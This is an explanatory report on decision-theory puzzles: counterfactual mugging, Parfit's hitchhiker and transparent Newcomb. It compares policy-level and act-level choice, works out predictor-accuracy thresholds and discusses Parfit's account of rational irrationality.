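# Paying in counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker: when the best policy calls for an act that seems to betray the agent's goal

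## Three cases in which the best plan calls for a losing act

Counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In both, someone predicts whether the agent would hand over money in a certain situation, and treats the agent well or badly based on that prediction. Before the prediction is made, the agent's best plan is to pay if the situation arises. But by the time it arises, the predictor has already acted, so paying only loses the agent money. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would pay.

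Much of the dispute depends on the difference between an act and a policy. An act is what the agent does when it faces a particular choice, given what it knows at the time. A policy specifies an act for every observation the agent might make. "If I reach town, I pay the driver" is part of a policy, while putting a card into the cash machine is an act. The best policy can include an act that, considered alone, is worse than its alternative.

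### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit presents the hitchhiker case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) while examining the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that their own life go as well as possible for them. In the case, a traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The traveller stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. The traveller cannot pay on the spot and can only promise to pay on arrival.

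The offer fails because the traveller cannot lie convincingly and is, in Parfit's phrase, "never self-denying". A blush or a tone of voice always gives the traveller's lies away, and someone who is never self-denying never does what they believe will be worse for them. Once the traveller is home, paying would be worse for them than not paying. The traveller knows this, and so knows that they would not keep the promise. The stranger can tell, and the traveller spends the night in the desert.

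Parfit wanted an example of a theory of rationality that leaves people worse off even when they follow it without error. He sets aside cases like that of a thief who steals whenever it looks safe and is often caught, because the thief does badly through poor judgement. The hitchhiker makes no such mistake and is harmed instead by a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way when a certain situation arises. Parfit's other example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression, but who would be even unhappier, from boredom, if she cared less. Her overwork is bad for her only if happiness is what makes a life go well, so Parfit adds the hitchhiker for readers who reject that assumption.

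Parfit argues that the traveller cannot secure the ride simply by deciding, there in the desert, to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. A traveller who knows that they never act against their own interest knows that they will not pay. Such a person would have been better off being trustworthy, although on the self-interest theory paying would still be irrational.

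Later writers raised the stakes and put figures on them. In the 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, quoted on the wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who reads faces extremely well, and he wants $100 from a cash machine in town. This report uses the figures from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). The fare is $1,000, and death is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and cannot enforce payment in town. Dollars stand for utility, which measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent.

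If the driver always predicts correctly whether the traveller will pay, and a safe arrival with nothing paid counts as zero, then a traveller who will pay ends at −$1,000, while one who will not is left in the desert and ends at −$1,000,000. The policy of paying is therefore better by $999,000. Once the traveller is in town, however, paying gives −$1,000 and refusing gives 0, so refusing is better by $1,000. Occasional mistakes by the driver would change the sums but not remove the conflict between the best policy and the best act.

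The later version also changes the question. Parfit asked which disposition it would be better to have, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares ask what the traveller should do after reaching town. Many people would pay out of gratitude or to keep their word. Their choice poses no puzzle, because paying gives them something they value. The 2009 post rules out these motives by making both parties perfectly selfish. Parfit comes close to ruling them out too, because his traveller never acts against their own interests.

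### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an agent who is asked to pay but, unlike the traveller who got a ride, has received nothing and never will. It borrows Omega, a being with superhuman powers of prediction that already figured in discussions on the site. Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails, so it is asking the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

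To compare the options Nesov uses expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it as a weighted average. Parfit gives a simple instance. If an act has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing a benefit B, and a one-in-ten chance of costing something worth twice as much, its expected benefit is 0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B, or 0.7B. Written generally, for an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on:

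EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ given *a*) × U(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ given *a*) × U(*o*₂) + …

The main theories of rational choice all use a formula of this kind. They differ on the meaning of "given *a*" and on which facts the agent should treat as settled when assigning probabilities.

In Nesov's case the coin could have landed either way, and each outcome is a branch. An agent that pays when asked has an expected payoff over both branches of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. An agent that refuses has an expected payoff of zero, because no money changes hands in either branch. Each 0.5 comes from the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it held, or would have held, before learning the facts of the case. The definition includes "would have held" because the agent had never heard of the game while the coin was in the air. A judgement made from the prior is called ex ante.

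An agent updates when it replaces its prior with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. After Omega's announcement, an agent that updates gives tails a probability of 1. The same formula now gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Neither calculation contains an error, and the agent's desires are the same in both.

Nesov added several conditions to rule out easy answers. One is that the agent knows that Omega is completely honest, so it cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the story is probably a scam. Commenters under the post tested this condition by raising the stakes. One had Omega ask for fifteen murders instead of $100. Another replied that an agent facing such a demand is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega, a problem that hardly arises at $100. A third called this reply a dodge, since one can still ask what a sane agent should do.

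The agent also has no chance to prepare. With warning, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega's request. On tails, it would then have lost $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so paying would have needed no defence. A step that guarantees a later act, or penalizes departing from it, is called a precommitment. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss, so only its own reasoning can lead it to pay.

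The deal happens once. If Omega returned every week, paying could make sense as a way to get Omega to predict payment in later rounds, and an agent who reliably paid would expect a net gain of $495,000 over a hundred tosses. Nesov also stipulates that the agent's choice changes nothing else in reality, so paying the $100 can't earn the agent a good reputation or a later favour.

Nesov's last condition is that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of worlds, and that the agent does not care about the rest. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a toss that depends on a quantum event comes out both ways, in different worlds. An agent that saw tails could then regard its $100 as the price of a real $10,000 for a counterpart elsewhere. Nesov's condition removes this reason to pay, because the $10,000 now belongs only to a branch that did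 not happen.

An everyday example from the comments shows why Nesov's conditions matter. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100 back. One commenter thought you owe it to him, and another pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others replied that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth having, and that repaying him encourages him to do the same again. Nesov's conditions rule out both reasons. Another commenter noticed that nothing in the story makes Bob giving you a winning ticket depend on whether you would pay for a losing one, and without that link the case is not counterfactual mugging.

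The idea is older than its name. A commenter under Nesov's post recalled that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007, which came from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a wanderer in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The wanderer may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the wanderer a gold coin, but only if the wanderer would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and then to keep to the plan. A wanderer who follows this rule gives the penny. Because the meetings happen daily, a generous wanderer can expect to collect gold eventually. Nesov's agent has no such prospect, so Nesov's case is harder.

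### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the third case, the agent forgoes a gain instead of making a payment. The case is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. In the original, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A, and she has since gone away.

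Newcomb's problem divides the two standard theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, the best act is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option causally, not merely as a matter of evidence. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Both boxes together are worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

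In evidential decision theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. The agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If it takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

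In another variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006, box B is transparent too. The agent sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. The million is there because the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Her rule has to specify what the agent sees, because some agents would take both boxes on finding B full and only B on finding it empty. If she simply forecast "one box" or "two" and filled B or left it empty to match, such an agent would always prove her wrong.

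Causal and evidential decision theorists both take both boxes here. For causal decision theorists nothing has changed, and they still gain $1,000 by taking the second box. Evidential decision theorists have already seen the million, so they would learn nothing more about box B by leaving the $1,000. Both also refuse to pay in town, where the traveller already knows that the rescue has happened, and in front of Omega, where the agent already knows that the coin fell tails. An agent that reasons this way will seldom see a full box B, because the predictor will usually have foreseen its choice.

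Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are the same problem. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000, whether in town or in front of two full boxes. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to presentation. Death in the desert is vivid in one story and visible cash in the other, and refusing to pay the driver looks like betraying a rescuer. The two problems match exactly for a selfish agent, but not for someone who minds breaking a promise, because refusing to pay the driver breaks one and taking both boxes does not. The boxes are therefore a useful check on whether a person's verdict about the hitchhiker rests on the structure of the choice or on loyalty to the driver.

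With a predictor who makes no mistakes, the figures for the three cases are these:

| Case | What the agent knows when it chooses | The losing act | Cost of the act at that point | Advantage of the policy, judged ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It is safe in town | Paying the fare | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Giving Omega the money | $100 | $4,950 |
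| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes are full | Leaving the smaller sum | $1,000 | $999,000 |

In the second row, counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays never receives the benefit of its policy. A traveller who pays has already been rescued, and an agent that leaves the thousand gets the million. An agent that pays Omega on tails only loses $100, because the $4,950 is an average over heads and tails and this agent experiences only tails. Someone could therefore accept the losing act in the other two cases and still refuse to pay Omega.

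### Two questions about the payer

Yudkowsky and Soares note that followers of both standard theories, if told about the transparent boxes in advance, would commit to leaving the thousand. The dispute is about agents that have made no such commitment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes one that, in front of the transparent boxes, realises it would have liked to commit earlier and decides to act as though it had. The paper also suggests that all the theories it discusses could be seen as ways of calculating the expected utility of following a decision rule. Some condition that calculation on the current observation and others do not. Updateless choice means doing what the best policy, judged by the prior, prescribes for the current observation.

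Nesov closed his challenge by asking whether giving up the $100 is "an example of winning". The word recalls a slogan from an earlier essay on the site, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that rational agents should win. The slogan does not settle the question, because whether the payer has won depends on which comparison counts. On tails, the agent that refuses ends up $100 richer than the one that pays, but across both branches the payer does better by $4,950 on average.

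These cases raise two questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other. The first is whether it is rational to pay if the agent has made no precommitment and knows how the coin fell or that it is safe in town. The second is whether paying violates the goal that would have led the agent to choose the policy.

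## Why choosing act by act and choosing a whole policy give different answers

Two agents can share the same prior and the same desires and still disagree about paying, if one evaluates the act in front of it and the other evaluates a whole policy. The difference lies in whether the calculation includes what the agent has just observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* sets out the rival formulas. With *d* for an act, *x* for the agent's observation and π for a policy, they amount to this:

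- Causal decision theory: choose the act with the highest E[U | do(*d*), *x*].
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act with the highest E[U | *d*, *x*].
- Policy choice: choose the policy with the highest E[U | do(π)].

E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. "Do" means that the calculation sets the act or policy from outside, as an experimenter assigns a treatment, so the choice is not evidence about its own causes. The observation *x* appears in both formulas for acts but not in the formula for policies.

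### The two calculations in each case

In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is $5,000 from heads minus $50 from tails. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, the calculation no longer includes the $5,000 and counts the $100 loss in full. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* writes the calculation before the flip in utilities instead of dollars, as 0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U($10,000). The policy of paying is therefore best for any agent that would accept a fair coin flip to lose $100 or win $10,000.

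Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker predicts correctly 99% of the time, whether the traveller would pay or refuse, and count death as a loss of $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay has a 99% chance of a ride that costs $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying in the desert, so the policy is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. A traveller who would refuse has a 99% chance of dying and a 1% chance of a free ride, so that policy is worth −$990,000. Paying is the better policy by $979,010, even though a traveller who has already reached town would be $1,000 better off refusing.

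The transparent boxes give the same two differences, one between policies and one between acts. An agent that leaves the thousand when both boxes are full, and takes it when box B is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The first policy is again better by $979,010. But an agent in front of two full boxes is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so taking both gains it $1,000.

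A causal decision theorist judges a single act in two steps. The theorist first assigns probability 1 to what the agent has observed, whether that is the full box, the rescue or the result of the coin toss. The theorist then uses the "do" operation to change the act while holding everything earlier fixed, so the options differ only in the money that the agent hands over or leaves behind.

Evidential decision theory also recommends against paying in both cases, but the argument is longer. In the original Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about the agent's decision rule, the rule is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. If the agent can see inside the box, the act gives it no further evidence about the contents. Similarly, once the hitchhiker is in town, paying gives him no further evidence about whether he gets the ride. In counterfactual mugging,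 the agent never sees the prediction, so paying is still evidence that Omega expected payment. But that prediction earns the agent money only if the coin lands heads, and the agent knows it landed tails.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that the policy chooser answers differently about the transparent boxes because it omits the observation *x* from its calculation, not because it has an unusual idea of causation. A causal decision theorist who omitted *x* would also leave the thousand.

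*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models an agent that can see the prediction and concludes, "perhaps surprisingly", that evidential decision theory still prescribes taking one box, whereas the usual verdict is to take both. The paper's conclusion cannot follow if the agent is already certain that the box is full and could still do either act, because taking both boxes then yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. It can follow if the calculation does not fix the contents before comparing the acts, or if the predictor is perfect. With a perfect predictor, an agent never sees a full box and takes both, so that combination has probability zero and the expected utility conditional on it is undefined. If the predictor has a small chance of error, that expected utility is defined and the usual verdict holds.

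### When the best act belongs to the best policy

In most decisions it makes no difference whether the agent plans in advance or waits for the facts. The reason is a short proof. Suppose the agent will make one of several observations, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and that a policy π prescribes the act π(*x*) for each. Let u(*x*, *d*) be the expected payoff of doing *d* after observing *x*. Assume that this payoff depends only on the act the agent takes there, and that the policy has no influence on how likely each observation is. The value of the policy is then

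EU(π) = P(*x*₁) × u(*x*₁, π(*x*₁)) + P(*x*₂) × u(*x*₂, π(*x*₂)) + …

Each act appears in exactly one term, so the agent can maximize the sum by picking the act with the highest u in each term separately. A term's probability does not change which act is best in it, as long as the probability is above zero. The act with the highest u(*x*, *d*) is also the one an agent would choose after updating on *x*, so the best act after updating is always part of a best policy.

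Statisticians call this agreement dynamic consistency. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, cite it as a well-known property of rules that maximise expected payoff under a single prior. They also assume that the agent can combine rules freely, following one for some observations and another for the rest. Without that freedom, an agent could not improve one term while leaving the others unchanged.

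Counterfactual mugging breaks the assumption that an act affects the payoff only for the coin result on which the agent takes it. If Omega gave the agent $10,000 on heads whatever it would have done on tails, the policy of paying on tails would be worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing would be worth $5,000, so refusing would be both the best act and the best policy. In the original mugging, Omega gives the $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails. Paying therefore adds a loss of $50 to the tails term of the policy's expected value and a gain of $5,000 to the heads term. An agent that updates on tails drops the heads term, so it counts only the loss.

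In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes, the probability of an observation depends on the policy, which violates the assumption about probabilities. A traveller who would pay reaches town 99% of the time and one who would refuse reaches it 1% of the time, because what happens in the desert depends on what the traveller would do in town. An agent that has updated on being in town assigns that observation a probability of 1 whichever act it is considering, so its calculation leaves out the policy's effect on the chance of reaching town.

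A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, makes a related point using a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. In the theorem, the agent chooses among functions from things it does not control to things it cares about. One of the conditions fails if the value of doing something in one state depends on what the agent would do in another. A whole policy for the mugging fits the theorem because it sets a payoff for heads and a payoff for tails, but "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" do not fit if the agent tries to value them from the tails branch alone.

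Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that agents that choose policies do better where the two methods differ. Such an agent can always choose the policy an updating agent would follow, and it can also choose policies that an updating agent cannot follow. Its expected outcome before it observes anything is therefore at least as good as the updating agent's, though it may do worse in some branches.

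The best policy can also call for refusing to pay, even when refusing loses more money. In an example from the same paper, a researcher can perfectly predict a wealthy computer program that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program sends $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is released, the program does better by paying, because it loses $100 million instead of at least $150 million. But a policy of refusing is better overall, because the researcher would predict the refusal and never release the virus, so the program would lose nothing.

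### How accurate the predictor must be

The advantage of the policy does not require a perfect predictor. Let *a* be the probability of a correct forecast, the same for agents that would pay and agents that would refuse. In the mugging, an agent that would pay receives the $10,000 on heads with probability *a*. An agent that would refuse receives it with probability 1 − *a*, when Omega wrongly expects payment. The policies are worth:

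EU(pay) = 0.5 × *a* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × $10,000

Paying is better when (2*a* − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, so Omega's accuracy *a* must be above 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

For the hitchhiker, the corresponding values are:

EU(pay) = *a* × (−$1,000) + (1 − *a*) × (−$1,000,000)

EU(refuse) = *a* × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − *a*) × $0

The first is larger when 1,999,000 × *a* is more than 1,000,000, so *a* must be above about 0.50025. The transparent boxes have the same threshold if the agent takes both boxes when it finds B empty. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two problems are equivalent.

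The threshold rises when the losing act gives up more relative to the prize. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning agent on the original Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The main prize is 10 units, and taking one box is the best policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. By the same algebra, taking one box is best when (2*a* − 1) × 10 exceeds the value of the second box, so a threshold of 0.55 implies a second box worth 1 unit. The agent consistently found the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

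An overall success rate can be misleading if the predictor recognises one kind of agent better than the other. Suppose 90% of people would pay Omega, and Omega expects everyone to pay. Omega is then right 90% of the time, but a refuser has the same chance of the $10,000 as a payer, so paying gains nothing. With the mugging's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the chance that Omega rewards an agent is more than one percentage point higher for one that would pay than for one that would refuse.

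None of this affects the calculation after updating. An agent that knows the coin fell tails loses $100 by paying, whether Omega is right 51% or 100% of the time.

### Who receives the gain

The three cases look alike in their thresholds, but the mugging is the only one in which the agent that pays never receives the benefit of its policy. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem in which an agent does better by choosing from its prior. In "all-upside" problems, the gain goes to the agent that makes the choice. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the choosing agent no longer believes in. Demski adds that in these problems, the claim that choosing from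 the prior has a higher expected value depends entirely on that prior.

The LessWrong wiki page *Counterfactual Mugging* classes the mugging as mixed-upside, but not Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker. By the same reasoning, the transparent boxes belong with the hitchhiker. Demski describes all-upside cases as ones where the agent gets a higher expected value "at the point of decision". But a traveller in town has already been rescued and gains nothing further by paying, so the hitchhiker counts as all-upside only if the benefits the traveller already has are included.

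Commenters under the post disagreed about how to distinguish the two kinds of problem. One argued that in both kinds the gains go to different possible selves. On this view, the mugging differs because the agent still faces Omega after the coin lands tails whether or not it pays, while in Agent Simulates Predictor a different act would mean that the situation never arose. By this test, the hitchhiker's problem is like Agent Simulates Predictor if the driver predicts perfectly, because a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town.

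A reply accepted the point but distinguished the cases by risk. Committing to either kind of choice rules out some possible worlds, which is definitely an improvement when the choice is all-upside but an uncertain gamble when it is mixed-upside. The reply added that this distinction might not always match the one based on whether the agent's situation would still exist. Demski later wrote, similarly, that an all-upside case involves no trade-off, so the agent only has to recognise the better strategy.

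The two lines do differ in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant that the wiki page credits to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. Once the coin has fallen, paying costs $100 and has no effect on the $10,000. An agent that always refuses gets nothing, while one that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Always paying therefore involves no gamble, and the agent that pays receives the gain. But as in the original mugging, an agent that refused would still be in the same situation.

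The distinction based on risk also shifts when the predictor makes mistakes. If the driver predicts perfectly, someone who would pay is certain to survive and lose $1,000, while someone who would refuse is certain to die. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred gets a free ride, which is better than any outcome a payer can get. Paying is still a far better policy, but it is now a gamble because the driver may be wrong.

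Another commenter doubted that the distinction mattered, arguing that an agent offered the chance today to become one that will pay Omega tomorrow should accept by ordinary expected-utility reasoning in either type of problem. Demski kept the distinction mainly because mixed-upside cases become much harder when the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact the agent has not yet worked out. However, Demski reported no significant results from treating the two types separately.

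### A card game with the same structure

Counterfactual mugging can seem like a trick because a stranger with unusual powers turns up and demands money. Scott Garrabrant devised a card game that removes the stranger's offer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the game in *Embedded Agency* as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in another room and cannot see her face. They play once, and Alice's card is low.

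If Alice shows a low card, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows. But if her policy is to show low cards, her silence gives away a high card, so Bob states 1 and she loses a dollar. Her expected loss under this policy is 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50¢. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing from her silence and states one half, so she loses 25¢ with either card. Before the deal, Alice would therefore want to commit to silence, even though staying silent with a low card costs her 25¢ that she could save by showing it.

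Partial secrecy is worse for Alice than full secrecy. If she shows a low card with probability *q* and never shows a high one, Bob assigns probability 1/(2 − *q*) to a high card when she shows nothing. Her expected loss is then 1/(2(2 − *q*)) dollars, which rises from 25¢ when *q* is 0 to 50¢ when *q* is 1.

The low card corresponds to tails. A policy of staying silent loses Alice 25¢ with a low card and saves her 75¢ with a high one. Bob has made no demand and is only trying to estimate the card correctly. According to the wiki page, Garrabrant prefers this version for a similar reason, namely that the player creates the mugging-like situation by wanting to withhold information. This version also makes the link between branches easier to understand, because silence can hide a high card only if Alice would also be silent with a low one.

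### Plans and acts that part for other reasons

Plan and act can conflict even when the agent has not learned which branch they are in. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* analyses an example called Newcomb Insurance, from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent first chooses whether to take only an opaque box or to take a transparent box as well. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

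An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right. Yet every plan that includes this bet is worse than some other plan, whatever the prediction was:

| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a right prediction | $25 | $25 |
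| One box, bet on a wrong prediction | $75 | $75 |

The second plan beats the first in both columns, and the fourth beats the third. Schwarz would have expected choosing a plan and choosing act by act to give the same answer if the agent's desires stay the same, it updates in the standard way, and it knows that it will choose rationally at each step. These conditions plausibly hold here, and the agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices. Schwarz, who favours a form of causal decision theory, accepts the mismatch. The agent controls only its present act, and evaluating the choices as a single plan treats the agent as though it controlled both at once.

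Lim and Park study a conflict that involves no predictor. In their cases, a decision maker chooses a rule before seeing any data and may want to abandon it afterwards. One common way to choose is to take the minimax-regret rule, which is the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best achievable if the truth were known.

In an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, 550 of the 1,000 people given an old treatment recover, a success rate of 0.55, and 99 of the 100 people given a new treatment recover, a success rate of 0.99. The minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by multiplying the number of people who received it by the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. The new treatment scores 100 × 0.49 = 49 and the old one scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so the rule selects the old treatment, even though almost anyone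 looking at the results would choose the new one.

The example is extreme, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each person to a treatment, and a fair coin would almost never send 1,000 people one way and 100 the other. But Lim and Park also find in simulations that the rule disagrees with a conventional statistical test at a non-negligible rate, especially when success rates are near 0 or 1. To justify the rule's choice in Stoye's example by expected utility, one would have to be certain that the two success rates differ by about 0.023, but the observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of less than 0.02.

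Here the criterion causes the conflict. Minimax regret evaluates a rule by its worst case over all states of the world, which is not a sum with a separate term for each observation. Lim and Park restore agreement by replacing the criterion with an average of the evaluations the decision maker expects to make after seeing the data. This would not reconcile the two verdicts on counterfactual mugging, because the agent there uses expected utility both before and after the toss. In their model, a payoff depends only on the state of the world and the act taken, so the model cannot represent an Omega that rewards the agent on heads for what it would do on tails.

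## The case for refusing, and for binding oneself beforehand

Many philosophers hold that the traveller should keep the fare once in town, and that the agent facing Omega should keep the $100 once the coin has landed tails. On their view, whether an act is rational depends on what it can still bring about, and by then paying can bring about only a loss. They accept the arithmetic showing that it is better to be someone who pays, and with enough warning they would often take steps to become such a person, but they deny that this makes the payment itself rational.

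### Rational irrationality

On the self-interest theory that Parfit examines, paying in town is irrational because it makes the traveller worse off. The theory also holds that the most rational disposition is never to be self-denying, and a traveller with that disposition is left in the desert.

Parfit sees no contradiction, because calling a disposition the most rational is different from advising people to have it. The theory gives people the aim of having a good life, and being rational is not a separate aim, though it may be part of a good life. A traveller who would do better as a trustworthy person therefore has most reason to become trustworthy, and would be irrational to pass up the chance. The traveller will then keep some promises to their own disadvantage, and according to the theory each of those acts will be irrational.

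To show that any plausible theory can have this implication, Parfit tells a story called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he hands over the gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can identify the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room and urges the robber to kill the children, though he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer get him to open the safe, so the robber's only option is to flee.

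It is rational for the man to drink the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses it to reject the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational. That principle would have made paying rational for a trustworthy traveller. While the robber is in the house, the man would be irrational to bring himself back to his senses, yet his acts are still crazy.

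The philosopher David Gauthier, who holds that acts are rational if they come from an advantageous disposition, objected that the man's ravings are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, removes this use by changing the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being in the drugged state protects the family, but these acts only do harm.

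Parfit also holds that the policy of being trustworthy succeeds because of the disposition, and that the resulting acts that leave the agent worse off are its "unwelcome side-effects". In the desert, the driver responds to the traveller's face and voice, and the payment comes later and does nothing for the traveller. The philosopher David Lewis similarly held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, because the intention may prevent the attack, but that retaliating afterwards would still be irrational. A contributor to *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a 2009 discussion on LessWrong, likened retaliating to handing over $100 on tails in counterfactual mugging, and the enemy's decision not to attack to the $10,000 on heads.

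The hitchhiker's payment is harder to separate from the disposition than the drugged man's ravings are. The drugged man could have been immune to threats without burning anything, but if the driver predicts perfectly, the hitchhiker cannot get the ride and then fail to pay. Parfit can accept this, because Kate, the writer who works herself into exhaustion, similarly cannot have the desires that are best for her without sometimes freely choosing to do what is worse for her. She concludes that these acts are irrational but that she is not, since it would be irrational to change the desires that lead to them. On this view, the hitchhiker's payment is still a loss, even though it comes with a good disposition.

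One objection is that a theory cannot demand the impossible, and Kate cannot both have the desires that are best for her and avoid every act that the theory counts as irrational. Parfit answers that the robbery puts the man in the same position on any plausible theory. He acts irrationally if he leaves the drug in the bottle, and he acts irrationally once he has drunk it. Parfit adds that Kate could work less if her desires were different. He holds that an act can be irrational even if the agent's own desires made it unavoidable.

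Parfit concedes that the self-interest theory is "indirectly self-defeating", meaning that some people who try to achieve its aim achieve it less well as a result. He denies that it fails in its own terms, because under the theory these people should lose the disposition that makes them do badly, if they can. Similarly, a doctor is not at fault if a patient ignores advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies.

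Some people might have to stop believing the theory to become trustworthy. According to the theory, it would then be rational for them to pay a hypnotist to make them believe that keeping promises is rational even when it is worse for them, and to make them forget the treatment. If this were true of everyone, the theory would be what Parfit calls self-effacing, because everyone who followed it would stop believing it. It could still be the best theory, since the benefits of holding a belief are not evidence that the belief is true.

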